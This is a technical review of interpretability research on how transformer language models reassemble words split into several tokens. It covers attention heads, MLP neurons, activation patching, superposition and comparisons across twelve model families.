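| Patched from the successful split | 27.6% | 1.76 | 26.8% | 1.89 |
| Successful split | 60.4% | 0.43 | 64.0% | 0.30 |

Both patches close around 40% of the gap in top-token agreement and around 60% of the gap in KL divergence. The model ends up with a vector closer to "poor" and also continues the text more as it would after "poor", though in most cases its top prediction is still different.

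Busigin and Pinter also tested whether the MLP output of layer 1 is necessary by removing it from runs that had been going well. Average canonicity fell substantially, from 0.95 to 0.78, but the word didn't disappear. Either MLPs in other layers do part of the same work, or some of the word comes through without this step.

The argument that the MLP *combines* the two tokens has a gap. In pairs with the same first token, the MLP output differs between the runs both because the second token is different and because its combination with the first is different. The patch transfers both differences, so some of the 52% could come from information about *or* alone, which the MLP would have written whatever came before. The unrelated-word control can't exclude this, because its donor differs from *po|or* in both tokens. A better donor would be *err|or*, patched into *po|et* and scored against "poor".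 It shares only the second token with *po|or*, so any advantage of *po|or* over it would have to come from the combination.

The pairs with the same last token help close this gap. That token can't explain any difference within a pair, and the signal from the first token still has to change the late vector in a way that fits the whole word. An MLP is the natural place for this change because combining tokens requires a nonlinear step. But these pairs don't show how much this particular MLP contributes.

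### The evidence for stored words

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether an MLP's output can be read as a word. They added typos that split single-token words into several tokens, then applied the logit lens to each MLP's output at the last token. For 70% of the words, the output of at least one layer was closest to the embedding of the original, correctly spelled word. This usually happened a few layers before the word became readable in the residual stream, as one would expect if the MLPs put it there.

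They then tested whether the word depends on those outputs. They took words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split off the ending, so that "eating" became *eat* and *ing*. For each word, they used the logit lens to find the layers whose MLP output could be read as the whole word, and set those outputs to zero. This affected about 5% of layers, or one or two of the 32. The share of words that the logit lens recovered from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

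The size of that drop is less impressive than it looks, because the outputs were selected by the same measure used to test the result, which is how much a vector points towards the embedding of "eating". Removing outputs that point towards "eating" will, almost by definition, leave a sum that points towards it less. Most of the random outputs didn't point that way to begin with, so removing them has less effect.

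A second experiment avoids this problem by examining the model's answer instead of a vector. Kaplan's group split single-token country names into two pieces and asked the model to complete "The capital of [country] is".

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Country name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, MLP outputs that carry the country's name removed | 41% |

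The fair comparison is between the last two rows. Random removal lowers the score by 14 percentage points, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute to interference with the model's recall of facts. Removing the outputs that carry the name lowers it by another 33 points, which is good evidence that the model uses them.

The control leaves some doubt because the outputs that carry a name probably cluster in certain layers, and removing any output from those layers may do more damage than removing one from a random layer. A control matched by layer would address this. An output that points towards "France" may also contain facts about France, in which case removing it would harm the answer even if the model still had the name from elsewhere.

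The two groups also place the MLP's contribution at different depths. Busigin and Pinter find a large effect in layer 1, whereas Kaplan and colleagues find that the MLPs' role emerges only around layers 3 and 4. The logit lens may detect the contribution later than patching does, because it identifies a word only when a vector resembles that word's embedding. An output in layer 1 can be essential to a word without resembling its embedding, and patching can still detect its effect. The findings are therefore compatible, since layer 1 could combine the pieces and MLPs a few layers later could make the result resemble the word's embedding.

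### Retrieval or composition

Both groups agree that attention gathers the pieces and the MLP produces the word, but they disagree about how the MLP does this. If it *retrieves* the word, training has stored something specific to "poor" in the weights, and *po* together with *or* activates it. If it *composes* the word, it applies one general transformation to any two pieces, and "poor" is the result for *po* and *or*.

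The retrieval view builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which describes each MLP neuron as having a key and a value. The key is the pattern that activates the neuron, and the value is the vector that the neuron then adds. In this view, the MLP resembles a table that compares the input with every key and returns the values of those that match.

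Busigin and Pinter argue that their results rule out such a lookup. When they scaled the MLP's output up or down, canonicity changed smoothly, with no sudden switch from one word to another, so they infer that the MLP composes continuously.

That inference doesn't hold. Scaling changes the output after the MLP has computed it, so it can't reveal how the MLP arrived at it. Suppose the MLP really were a dictionary, and returned a perfect stored vector *m* for "poor". Let *r* be the rest of the residual stream, with the same length as *m* and perpendicular to it. If an experimenter multiplies *m* by a factor α before adding it, the similarity of the sum to "poor" is

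$$\cos(r + \alpha m,\; m) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}}$$

This is 0 when α is 0, about 0.45 when α is 0.5, 0.71 when α is 1 and 0.89 when α is 2. The curve is perfectly smooth, and yet the vector came from a dictionary. (Later layers would bend the curve, but that would be their doing and not the MLP's.)

Busigin and Pinter also argue against a stricter view than its supposed defenders hold. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft". In their account, several vectors combine to form a word, and the model may store the same word in more than one layer. Geva and colleagues found much the same in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. They called most layer outputs "clearly compositional". In at least 68% of cases, the top-scoring token for the layer's whole output differed from the top-scoring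 token for every individual neuron's value.

Whether the MLP's output changes gradually or abruptly as its input changes is a separate question from whether its weights contain anything specific to individual words. A smooth function can still store thousands of words, just as a smooth curve can pass through any set of points, so evidence of smoothness does nothing to refute a soft lexicon.

The split *po|or* is as arbitrary as *pat* and *rolling*, so the model must have stored its connection with "poor" somewhere. But it can't have learned the connection by reading *po|or* repeatedly, because a word with its own token normally reaches the model whole. A split like this should be very rare in training, if it occurs at all. When the model still gets the word right, it must be generalizing from something else. It may have learned roughly how each token is spelled, so that it can compose the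 spellings and then retrieve the stored word that fits.

### Adding the pieces together

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested addition, a very simple kind of composition. They took 3,432 English words that are single tokens and split each into two pieces that are also tokens, such as *li* and *mit* for "limit". Then they ran the word and the pieces through a model separately and added the pieces' vectors.

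The sum need not lie in the same region as the whole word's vector, so they looked for a single rotation that would bring all the sums as close as possible to their words. If the columns of *X* are the sums and the columns of *Y* are the words' vectors, they sought

$$W^* = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\; \lVert WX - Y\rVert_F$$

They fitted the rotation on 2,745 words. For each of the remaining 687, they checked whether the rotated sum was closer to the right word than to any other.

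Addition worked well through most of the layers in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, and moderately well until the later layers in Falcon and Qwen 2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well with the initial embeddings, then failed almost immediately. Peng and colleagues take this to suggest "non-linear composition or memorization" in the Llama models. The result therefore excludes only the simplest kind of composition and leaves open whether these models compose words or memorize them.

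When they gave the Llama models both pieces together in one text, the sum matched the whole word much better in the middle layers. They see this as a possible sign of more memorization. Any kind of detokenization would also produce this result, because once the model has read both pieces, the vector at the last one may already represent the word, and the sum includes that vector.

In every model, addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words like "dog" or "progress", which they count as having none. One answer may not fit all words, since a model could build words like "prepared" largely from their parts and still need a stored entry for words like "dog".

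### Experiments that could separate the two views

To find out whether the MLP responds gradually or abruptly, one has to vary its *input* and watch its output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, provide a model for this. They took the residual-stream vectors *A* and *B* that two prompts produce after the first layer, and replaced *A* with a mixture of the two:

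$$A + \alpha(B - A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

They then ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final vector had moved. For clearly different prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, it changed almost evenly throughout. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, and models with random weights showed almost none.

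The same method would work for *po|or* and *err|or*. The experimenter would mix their attention outputs at layer 1, going from all *err* to all *po*, and feed each mixture to the MLP. The experimenter would need to measure that MLP's output directly, because a jump at the end of the model, where Janiak and colleagues measured, could arise in any of the later layers.

A strict lookup would produce two flat stretches with a jump between them, while a smooth transformation would produce steady change. A jump would be evidence against Busigin and Pinter. Steady change would rule out the strict lookup but not the soft lexicon.

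To test for storage, one needs combinations that the model can't have stored. Let *m(a, b)* be the MLP's output at the last token when the two tokens are *a* and *b*, and let *a′* and *b′* be other tokens. The part of the output that depends on the combination is then

$$I(a,b) = m(a,b) - m(a',b) - m(a,b') + m(a',b')$$

If each token contributed to the output independently, the four terms would cancel and *I* would be zero. The cancellation also removes whatever the MLP writes about the second token alone, which was the weakness of the patches in pairs with the same first token.

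*I* will usually be nonzero for a nonlinear function, so the useful comparison is between real words and combinations that never form a word. If the MLP retrieves words, *I* should be large and point towards a whole word's vector only for real words. If the MLP applies a general rule, *I* should behave similarly for invented words, at least when their pieces have a meaning.

*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) examines how language models handle invented Italian words, which "have no lexical entry to fall back on". The GPT-4o tokenizer splits one of them, *mesetta*, into *mes* and *etta*, and *etta* is an Italian diminutive ending. It splits another, *silargloipe*, into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, none of which suggests a meaning. A model that composes words by rule should derive some meaning from *mesetta* and very little from *silargloipe*. The study concludes that models show little of people's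 sensitivity to the parts of such words. This is some evidence against a general rule for composing meaning, although it concerns how models interpret a word overall, not what any one MLP computes.

A more direct test would be to delete a single word. If the weights contain an entry for "poor", it should be possible to disable the neurons responsible and stop the model from assembling *po|or*, while keeping other words built from *po* or *or*. If one general transformation produces all of these words, disrupting one should disrupt the others too. How feasible the test is depends on how many words each neuron responds to.

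## Neurons that respond to particular token sequences

Deleting "poor" from a model without harming its handling of other words may be difficult, because individual neurons often respond to many different sequences. One neuron in a small Pythia model responds both to "prime factors" and to a piece of certain German words, and only a combination of several such neurons identifies either sequence. The patching results come from Llama 2, which none of these studies used, so the link between the neuron evidence and the patching evidence is still an assumption.

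### How one neuron detects two tokens

Once a head has brought a record of the previous token to the current position, an MLP neuron can detect the pair very simply. Take an invented neuron with two inputs. The input *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the current token is *or*, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 if attention has brought a record of *po*. Otherwise they are 0. Both have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1.5:

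$$a = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

| Current token is *or* | Previous token was *po* | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 0.5 |

The neuron activates only when both tokens are present. This interaction comes entirely from the threshold. The test described earlier gives 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5 for this neuron, but without the threshold it would give 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

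In a real model, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> measure how strongly the residual stream points in two directions. If the head copied the embedding of *po* unchanged, the vector at *or* would contain the embeddings of both tokens. The vector at *po* in the reverse sequence *or|po* would contain them too, so the neuron would respond to both sequences. The head's value and output matrices can prevent this by writing "the previous token was *po*" in a different direction from "the current token is *po*".

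The activation also depends on the strength of the record. If the head gives *po* only 60% of its attention and *x*<sub>2</sub> falls to 0.6, the activation drops from 0.5 to 0.1. At 50% or below, the neuron doesn't activate. To detect a sequence of three tokens, a neuron could use three inputs and a threshold of 2.5, provided that attention had brought in information about both earlier tokens.

### Word neurons in SoLU models

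The early word neurons that Elhage and colleagues found, such as one that responds to *ing* in *Trend|ing*, behave like this. Their altered nonlinear function is called SoLU (softmax linear unit):

$$\operatorname{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \operatorname{softmax}(x)$$

Here *x* contains the inputs to all the neurons in a layer, so each neuron's output depends on the other neurons' inputs. If one of four neurons receives 4 and the others receive 0, the outputs are almost the same as the inputs. If all four receive 1, each outputs only 1/4. The layer therefore shrinks a pattern spread over many neurons, which makes training more likely to give that pattern its own neuron.

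To test whether this made neurons easier to interpret, three of the researchers compared SoLU models with ordinary models at five sizes. At each size, they looked at 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and asked whether a single explanation covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to about 60% in the SoLU models. In the 64-layer models, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

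The word neurons came from a more open-ended search through models of 16 to 64 layers, which also found early neurons for compound words and for single tokens in particular contexts. One neuron responds to *die* in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none responds to the English word. Others distinguish the character "<" in Python code from the same character in web markup or chat logs. Across the models, the researchers also noticed neurons for famous people and geographic regions.

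The altered function limits what these examples can show about ordinary models. On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, so Elhage and colleagues added a normalization step after it, which restored the performance. But normalization enlarges a vector that is small overall, so it can also restore the spread-out patterns that SoLU had suppressed. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, its weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. (This check was informal, and he knew which examples were which.)

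In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues said they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, because a neuron that activates strongly for one thing can activate weakly for many others. The *Trend|ing* neuron shows that a neuron can respond to a split word, but an ordinary model might represent the same word across several neurons.

### Compound words in Pythia

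In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using *sparse probing*. A sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most *k* neurons from a layer. With *k* = 1, it finds the single neuron whose activation best predicts a property of the text.

They chose 21 compounds whose two words mean something different together, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, the design called for three sets of 24-token passages:

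- 2,000 that ended with the compound
- 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word
- 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by a different word

They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe finds. A perfect probe scores 1. To score well, a neuron has to respond to the combination of tokens. A probe that responded to every *security* would find all the passages with "social security" but also pick up 4,000 others, so only a third of its detections would be correct and its F1 would be 0.5.

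Many single neurons separated the compound almost perfectly from the other passages, but on ordinary text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated sequences. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model activates on *factors* in "prime factors" and on *Coven* after "International". When Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 10 billion tokens of its training text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on *he* in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would conclude that the neuron helps assemble German words.

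A neuron that responds to several unrelated token sequences is called *polysemantic*. The same neuron can respond to both phrases and pieces of words, which is consistent with the finding that attention heads in GPT-2 treat the words of a phrase, such as *North* and *Korea*, much like the pieces of a single word, such as *sap* and *iens*.

### How shared neurons identify one sequence

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, while one layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia has 8,192 neurons. Most pairs are useless, but the useful ones probably far outnumber the neurons. In *superposition*, a model represents more properties than it has dimensions or neurons, so the properties have to share them.

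Sharing creates a problem that follows directly from the neuron's sum. If a neuron has enough weight on *social* and *security* to detect one pair, and enough on *prime* and *factors* to detect another, then "social factors" may also exceed its threshold. One neuron can't remember which first word belongs to which second word. Several neurons can, if each of them combines "social security" with different other sequences. The activations below are invented:

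| Sequence | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | **6** |
| prime factors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| social factors | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| side effects | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each neuron activates more strongly for some other sequence than for "social security", so no cut-off on a single neuron could identify it. A cut-off of 5 on the sum of the neurons' activations identifies it easily.

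Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model that respond to "social security" and mostly ignore pairs that contain only one of the two words. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated sequences, some of which may activate it more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in their text.

An idealized count shows how much room this creates. Suppose each sequence activates three neurons equally, and any two sequences have at most one neuron in common. Its own sequence then gives a set of three neurons a total of 3, and any other sequence gives it at most 1. Each sequence uses up three pairs of neurons, so the number of sequences that fit into a layer of 8,192 neurons is about

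$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{8192 \times 8191}{2} \approx 11 \text{ million}$$

Each neuron would take part in about 4,000 of them. The true capacity must be lower, because accidental pairs like "social factors" also activate neurons.

The drawback of this arrangement is *interference*. Whenever "prime factors" activates neuron A, the neuron also adds its part of the "social security" signal to the residual stream, and later layers have to treat that part as noise. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two cases. In alternating interference, one sequence is present, and a threshold works fairly well to keep the model from mistaking it for another. In simultaneous interference, both are present and their signals add up, which makes them much harder to separate.

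Token sequences are unusually well suited to superposition because they almost entirely avoid the harder case. Only one two-token sequence can end at a given position, so "social security" and "prime factors" never both activate there at full strength. Sequences of different lengths can still interfere, since a two-token and a three-token sequence can end at the same token.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In their idealized model, neurons that share sequences need large input weights and strongly negative biases, which act as thresholds. They found this combination mainly in the early layers of all seven models. This is weaker evidence for superposition than the "social security" case, because a neuron devoted to a single pair would also need a threshold, as the *po|or* neuron does.

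Neither finding shows that later layers use the sum. Researchers would have to intervene on the three neurons to find out whether the model still treats "social security" as a unit without them.

Such an intervention would resemble the deletion test for "poor". In the idealized layer, disabling the three neurons for *po|or* would remove its signal completely and weaken the signals of about 12,000 other sequences by a third each. The test could still work, because "poor" would lose far more of its signal than any other sequence. In real layers, the signal is probably spread over more neurons. For the compounds in Pythia, a few neurons usually scored highest, but all of the best 50 in a layer still scored well. Disabling only three might leave much of the signal in place, and disabling 50 would damage many more sequences.

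### Neurons that remove the token they detect

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and found neurons that look far more specialized. OPT's nonlinear function outputs exactly zero below a threshold, so a neuron is either active or not, and the researchers could record which tokens activated it.

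In this study, a neuron is a *token detector* if at most five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it activates at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appears. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors among its more than two million MLP neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title".

These neurons respond to the current token regardless of what precedes it, so they don't need attention. One neuron in layer 10 responds to several forms of "school" and also to *chool*, which is enough to identify the word. So for a few very distinctive pieces, a model may be able to recognize the word without attending to earlier tokens.

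Different layers mostly detect different tokens. In the largest model, no layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detect over 10,000. Voita and colleagues report that larger models also have more neurons specialized in sequences of two and three tokens, and that each layer likewise mostly detects sequences that earlier layers don't.

This finding seems to conflict with the Pythia neurons that respond to many different sequences, but the studies differ in model size and in the amount of text they used. The largest OPT model has about ten times as many parameters as the largest Pythia in Gurnee's study, so it has room for more dedicated neurons. Voita and colleagues identified detectors using a little over 5 million tokens, whereas Gurnee's group tested neuron 111 on 300 million and then on 10 billion. A neuron that looks dedicated in the smaller sample might also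 respond to rare sequences that don't occur there.

Voita and colleagues then applied the logit lens to each neuron's output vector to see what token detectors add to the residual stream, looking at the lowest scores as well as the highest. A neuron in layer 5 that responds to *weather* raises the scores of *patterns* and *conditions*, which often follow that word, and lowers the score of *weather*. For over 80% of token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that activate the neuron.

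*Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional* concludes that the model explicitly removes information about the current token, rather than just obscuring it with later additions. A random vector would point away from a given token about half the time, so doing so 80% of the time is a clear tendency. But a direction alone doesn't show how much of the information is removed. A model could also learn such an output for a simpler reason, to avoid repeating the token. OPT uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so if the embedding of *weather* stayed in the residual stream, it would make "weather weather" more likely. Subtracting the embedding prevents this, and the loss of information might be only a side effect.

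For split words, similar neurons could remove information about the token *or* once the model had formed "poor". But the 80% figure concerns single tokens, so it doesn't show that neurons for longer sequences do this. Probes that try to recover the separate tokens test more directly whether that information is lost.

Removal also doesn't seem to be the typical effect of early MLPs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares what neurons read from the residual stream with what they write back, across 12 models. In all of them, the early and middle layers tend to "enrich" the stream, while later layers tend more towards depletion. Both findings can be true, since token detectors are a small minority and a layer-wide summary can hide them. The models also differ, because a gated neuron multiplies two signals, unlike an OPT neuron.

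### Sequences that count only in German

Some neurons respond to a sequence only in the right kind of text. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied how this dependence arises in the smallest Pythia, which has six layers. Neuron 669 in layer 3 activates on German text. Later neurons respond to common German sequences and help predict how they continue, but only when the German neuron is active. In terms of the earlier example, the language works as a third input that the neuron needs to reach its threshold. (These neurons help continue a sequence, so they belong more to prediction than to detokenization.)

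Quirke and colleagues measured the dependence by fixing the German neuron's activation at its average on English text and recording how much worse the model became at predicting 189 three-token German sequences. They repeated this on versions of the model saved during training.

The model learned the sequences and the German neuron at about the same time, around the tenth saved version. At that point, interfering with the neuron hardly affected the model's predictions on the sequences. The effect became noticeable only around the thirtieth version and then grew gradually. By the end of training, interfering with the neuron more than doubled the model's prediction error on these sequences. The researchers had selected sequences for which the neuron mattered, so this figure doesn't describe German sequences in general.

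Strangely, the connection did not make the model noticeably better at predicting the sequences. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection reduces interference. Neurons shared by many sequences sometimes activate partially on unrelated text, and a neuron that also requires a German context will do so less often on English text. This explanation fits the results on compound words in Pythia, but they didn't test it.

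### First-layer neurons that respond to the wider text

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to broad properties of text, such as French or Python code, mainly in the middle layers of Pythia. But *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) shows that in the smallest GPT-2, even neurons in the first layer respond to the kind of text around them, not just to neighbouring tokens.

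Six of the 12 heads in that layer spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on what the tokens are. Their combined output is close to a weighted average over the text, so Gibson could approximate their effect on neuron *j* by a simple sum:

$$\sum_{i \le n} p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

Here *n* is the current position, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the weight these heads tend to give position *i*, and *c<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the amount by which the token at that position raises or lowers the neuron's input. Gibson calculated these amounts from the model's weights and measurements on a single sample text, and found over a hundred neurons with strong effects of this kind. They include neurons for astronomy, religious texts and computer code. Neuron 704 distinguishes British and other Commonwealth English from American English. *London*, *favour* and *centre* raise its input,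 while *Texas*, *favor* and *center* lower it.

On 1,000 web texts, the approximation's median correlation with the six heads' actual contribution was about 0.95. It did worse on the Bible, where very common words have unusual frequencies, and systematically underestimated the contribution there. Gibson used *the* as the current token throughout the comparison. The result therefore describes what the wider text contributes to a neuron, and other tokens or heads could still determine whether the neuron activates.

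Broad and local heads overlap. Heads 6 and 0 are among Gibson's six, and they also have the third and fourth highest affinity scores for tokens that often come before the current one. Heads 7 and 11, which have the two highest scores, are not among the six. The same head may therefore provide evidence about both the neighbouring token and the text as a whole, and a neuron could use both, much as the *die* neurons depend on a token and a language.

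The tokens that affect neuron 704 also include pieces of words. *Recogn*, *emphas* and *organis* raise its input, while the whole tokens *recognize* and *organized* lower it. This is probably because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "recognize" whole but splits "recognise" after *recogn*. So a piece like *recogn*, which means little by itself, is evidence of British spelling in the first layer, whether or not the model has joined it to *ise*.

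## Longer words and the number of layers the process takes

Since a previous-token head moves information only one position per layer, longer words should need more layers, unless some heads reach further back.

In Llama 2 7B, longer words take more layers, but the increase is uneven. Models with a different kind of position encoding take several more layers, even for two-token words.

### Depth and word length in Llama 2

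Busigin and Pinter extended their patching experiments to single-token words that they split into up to six tokens. They paired splits that differ only in the first token, such as *ant|ic|ipa|tion* and *part|ic|ipa|tion*. They then copied the last token's whole residual stream from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time, and looked for the first layer where this closed 80% of the gap in canonicity (similarity to the whole word's late-layer vector).

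| Tokens in the word | First layer at which the patch closes 80% of the gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 |

The third token adds three layers, and the next three tokens together add only one. This pattern doesn't fit a chain that needs one more layer for each token, although the first and last rows alone would.

Much of the jump in layers at three tokens comes from the distance between the differing token and the last one. In 4,609 pairs of three-token splits that differ only in the middle token, the patch closes 80% of the gap by layer 3. So an extra token adds one layer when the differing token is next to the last one, and moving the difference one position further back adds two more.

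These figures may overstate how many layers the model takes to form a word. In the patched run, later heads can still attend to the wrong first token, so the patch works fully only once the last position has almost stopped depending on the earlier tokens. The vector at that position might already represent the word a layer or two earlier.

### Relays through the middle tokens

Information from the first token can reach the last one directly, or it can pass through the tokens in between. To test the second route, Busigin and Pinter replaced the residual stream at a middle position in a successful run with the one from the failed run. Both runs have the same token at that position, so the two vectors can differ only in what attention has brought from the first token. If the replacement damages the word, the middle position must have been passing that information on.

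It damages the word only within a window of two or three layers. For the second token, the damage is greatest at layer 2, whether the word has three tokens or five. For the third token, it is greatest at layer 3. The layer where the damage peaks depends on the token's position in the word, not on the word's length.

Busigin and Pinter also replaced all the middle positions at once. This lowered canonicity most around layer 2, by 9% in three-token words and by 21% in five-token words.

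A drop of 21% sounds small, but canonicity can't fall to zero in this test. Going by the scores from the two-token pairs (0.44 for failed runs and 0.91 for successful ones), losing everything about the first token would have cost

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.44}{0.91} \approx 52\%$$

If five-token words have a similar floor, the relays account for about two-fifths of what the model could lose. The other three-fifths may not all have travelled directly, because the replacement leaves the first token intact and later heads can read it again.

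Replacing all the middle positions together does 1.4 times as much damage as the separate replacements combined in four-token words, and 1.6 times as much in five-token words. If the relays formed a simple chain, only the position that the information had just reached would matter at any given layer, and replacing all of them would do no more harm than replacing that one. Several positions must therefore carry the information at the same time and partly make up for one another, which may be why the fourth, fifth and sixth tokens add so little depth.

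Evidence from a different model also suggests a direct route. Lad and colleagues gave the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model sequences of 16 tokens, some of which ended in a four-token word. In those sequences, head 5 in layer 2 attended from the word's last token most strongly to its first token and less to the tokens in between. It didn't do this when the last four tokens formed no word. A head like this could carry information across three positions in one step, although the attention weights alone don't show that later layers use that information.

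### A five-token word, layer by layer

If "anticipation" is split as *an|t|ic|ipa|tion* and "participation" as *par|t|ic|ipa|tion*, their last four tokens are identical, so the model has to pass information that distinguishes *an* from *par* to *tion*. The timings below follow Busigin and Pinter's measurements on Llama 2, but the description of what information moves between tokens is an inference.

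1. **Layer 0.** The vector at *tion* contains little besides *tion* itself. In two-token words, patching the last position at this stage changed nothing.
2. **Layer 1.** Heads at *t* read from *an*. Heads at *tion* read mainly from nearby tokens, and some may already reach *an*.
3. **Layer 2.** The vector at *t* now matters most as a relay. Heads at later positions can read from it in layer 3 and pick up information about *an* without reaching the first position.
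4. **Layer 3.** The vector at *ic* has its greatest effect.
5. **Layer 4.** The same happens at *ipa*, next to the end of the word.
6. **Layers 5 and 6.** The vector at *tion* contains enough to identify "anticipation", and corrupting the middle tokens no longer does much harm.

Nobody has established what exactly a relay passes on. In two-token words, the layer 1 heads deliver little more than a record of the earlier token. But by the end of layer 2, the MLPs at *t* could already have combined *an* and *t* into "ant", which is itself a word. Later positions might then receive "ant" from one run and "part" from the other, and would have to turn them into "anticipation" and "participation".

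### Twelve models compared

Busigin and Pinter repeated the patching on twelve models from eight families. In every model, attention first transmits information from the earlier token, and the MLPs then produce output that the word depends on. The number of layers this takes varies widely. The last three columns of the table give the first layer at which the patch closes 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Gap closed after layer 1 | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
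|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 51.9% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 62.2% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
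| OPT 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize the number of layers the process takes as 1 to 5 for models with rotary position encoding and 5 to 10 for models that learn an embedding for each absolute position. For two-token words, the individual rotary models take only 1 to 3 layers.

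BLOOM, which uses ALiBi's distance penalty, falls between the two groups on two-token words but needs as many layers as GPT-2 XL on four-token words. Its last position also keeps attending to the first token for more than 15 layers.

Busigin and Pinter offer an untested explanation for the split. They suggest that a rotary model can pick out the neighbouring token in one step, while a model with learned absolute positions needs several layers because it must first work out from two separate position vectors that the tokens are neighbours.

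### GPT-J and GPT-Neo

Models from one family share much more than their position encoding, so the twelve models are not independent tests. All five models with learned positions also use GPT-2's tokenizer. If they were compared only with the other rotary models, the tokenizer would explain the split just as well as the position encoding.

GPT-J is the exception. It uses rotary encoding with GPT-2's tokenizer, and its training text was the Pile, the same as GPT-Neo's. Yet the patch closes 80% of the gap at layer 1 in GPT-J and only at layer 5 in GPT-Neo. After layer 1, it has closed 82.8% in GPT-J and 4.0% in GPT-Neo. Neither the tokenizer nor the training text can easily explain a difference that large.

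The pair still differ in size, since GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and GPT-Neo 1.3 billion. Other models in the table make size an unlikely explanation:

- Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B are smaller than GPT-Neo, but both reach 80% at layer 3.
- OPT 6.7B is larger than GPT-J, but it needs until layer 10, which is also later than its smaller sibling.
- Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B have identical figures at all three word lengths.

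The order of operations within a layer doesn't separate the groups either, since Pythia and Llama 2 differ in it and both are fast.

That leaves position encoding as the best candidate, but the models could also differ in other design choices. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would be a cleaner test. Even if the model with learned positions were slower, researchers would have to examine its attention heads to find out whether the delay comes from working out which token is adjacent.

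### Reading early and finishing late in GPT-2

The suggested explanation does not fit well with the weights of GPT-2. Kamoda and colleagues showed that in the smallest version, heads in layer 0 attend more to nearby tokens and to tokens that often precede the current one. So a model with learned absolute positions can roughly locate neighbouring tokens in its first layer. However, this preference covers the last few positions, whereas Busigin and Pinter's explanation is about a head that attends to exactly one.

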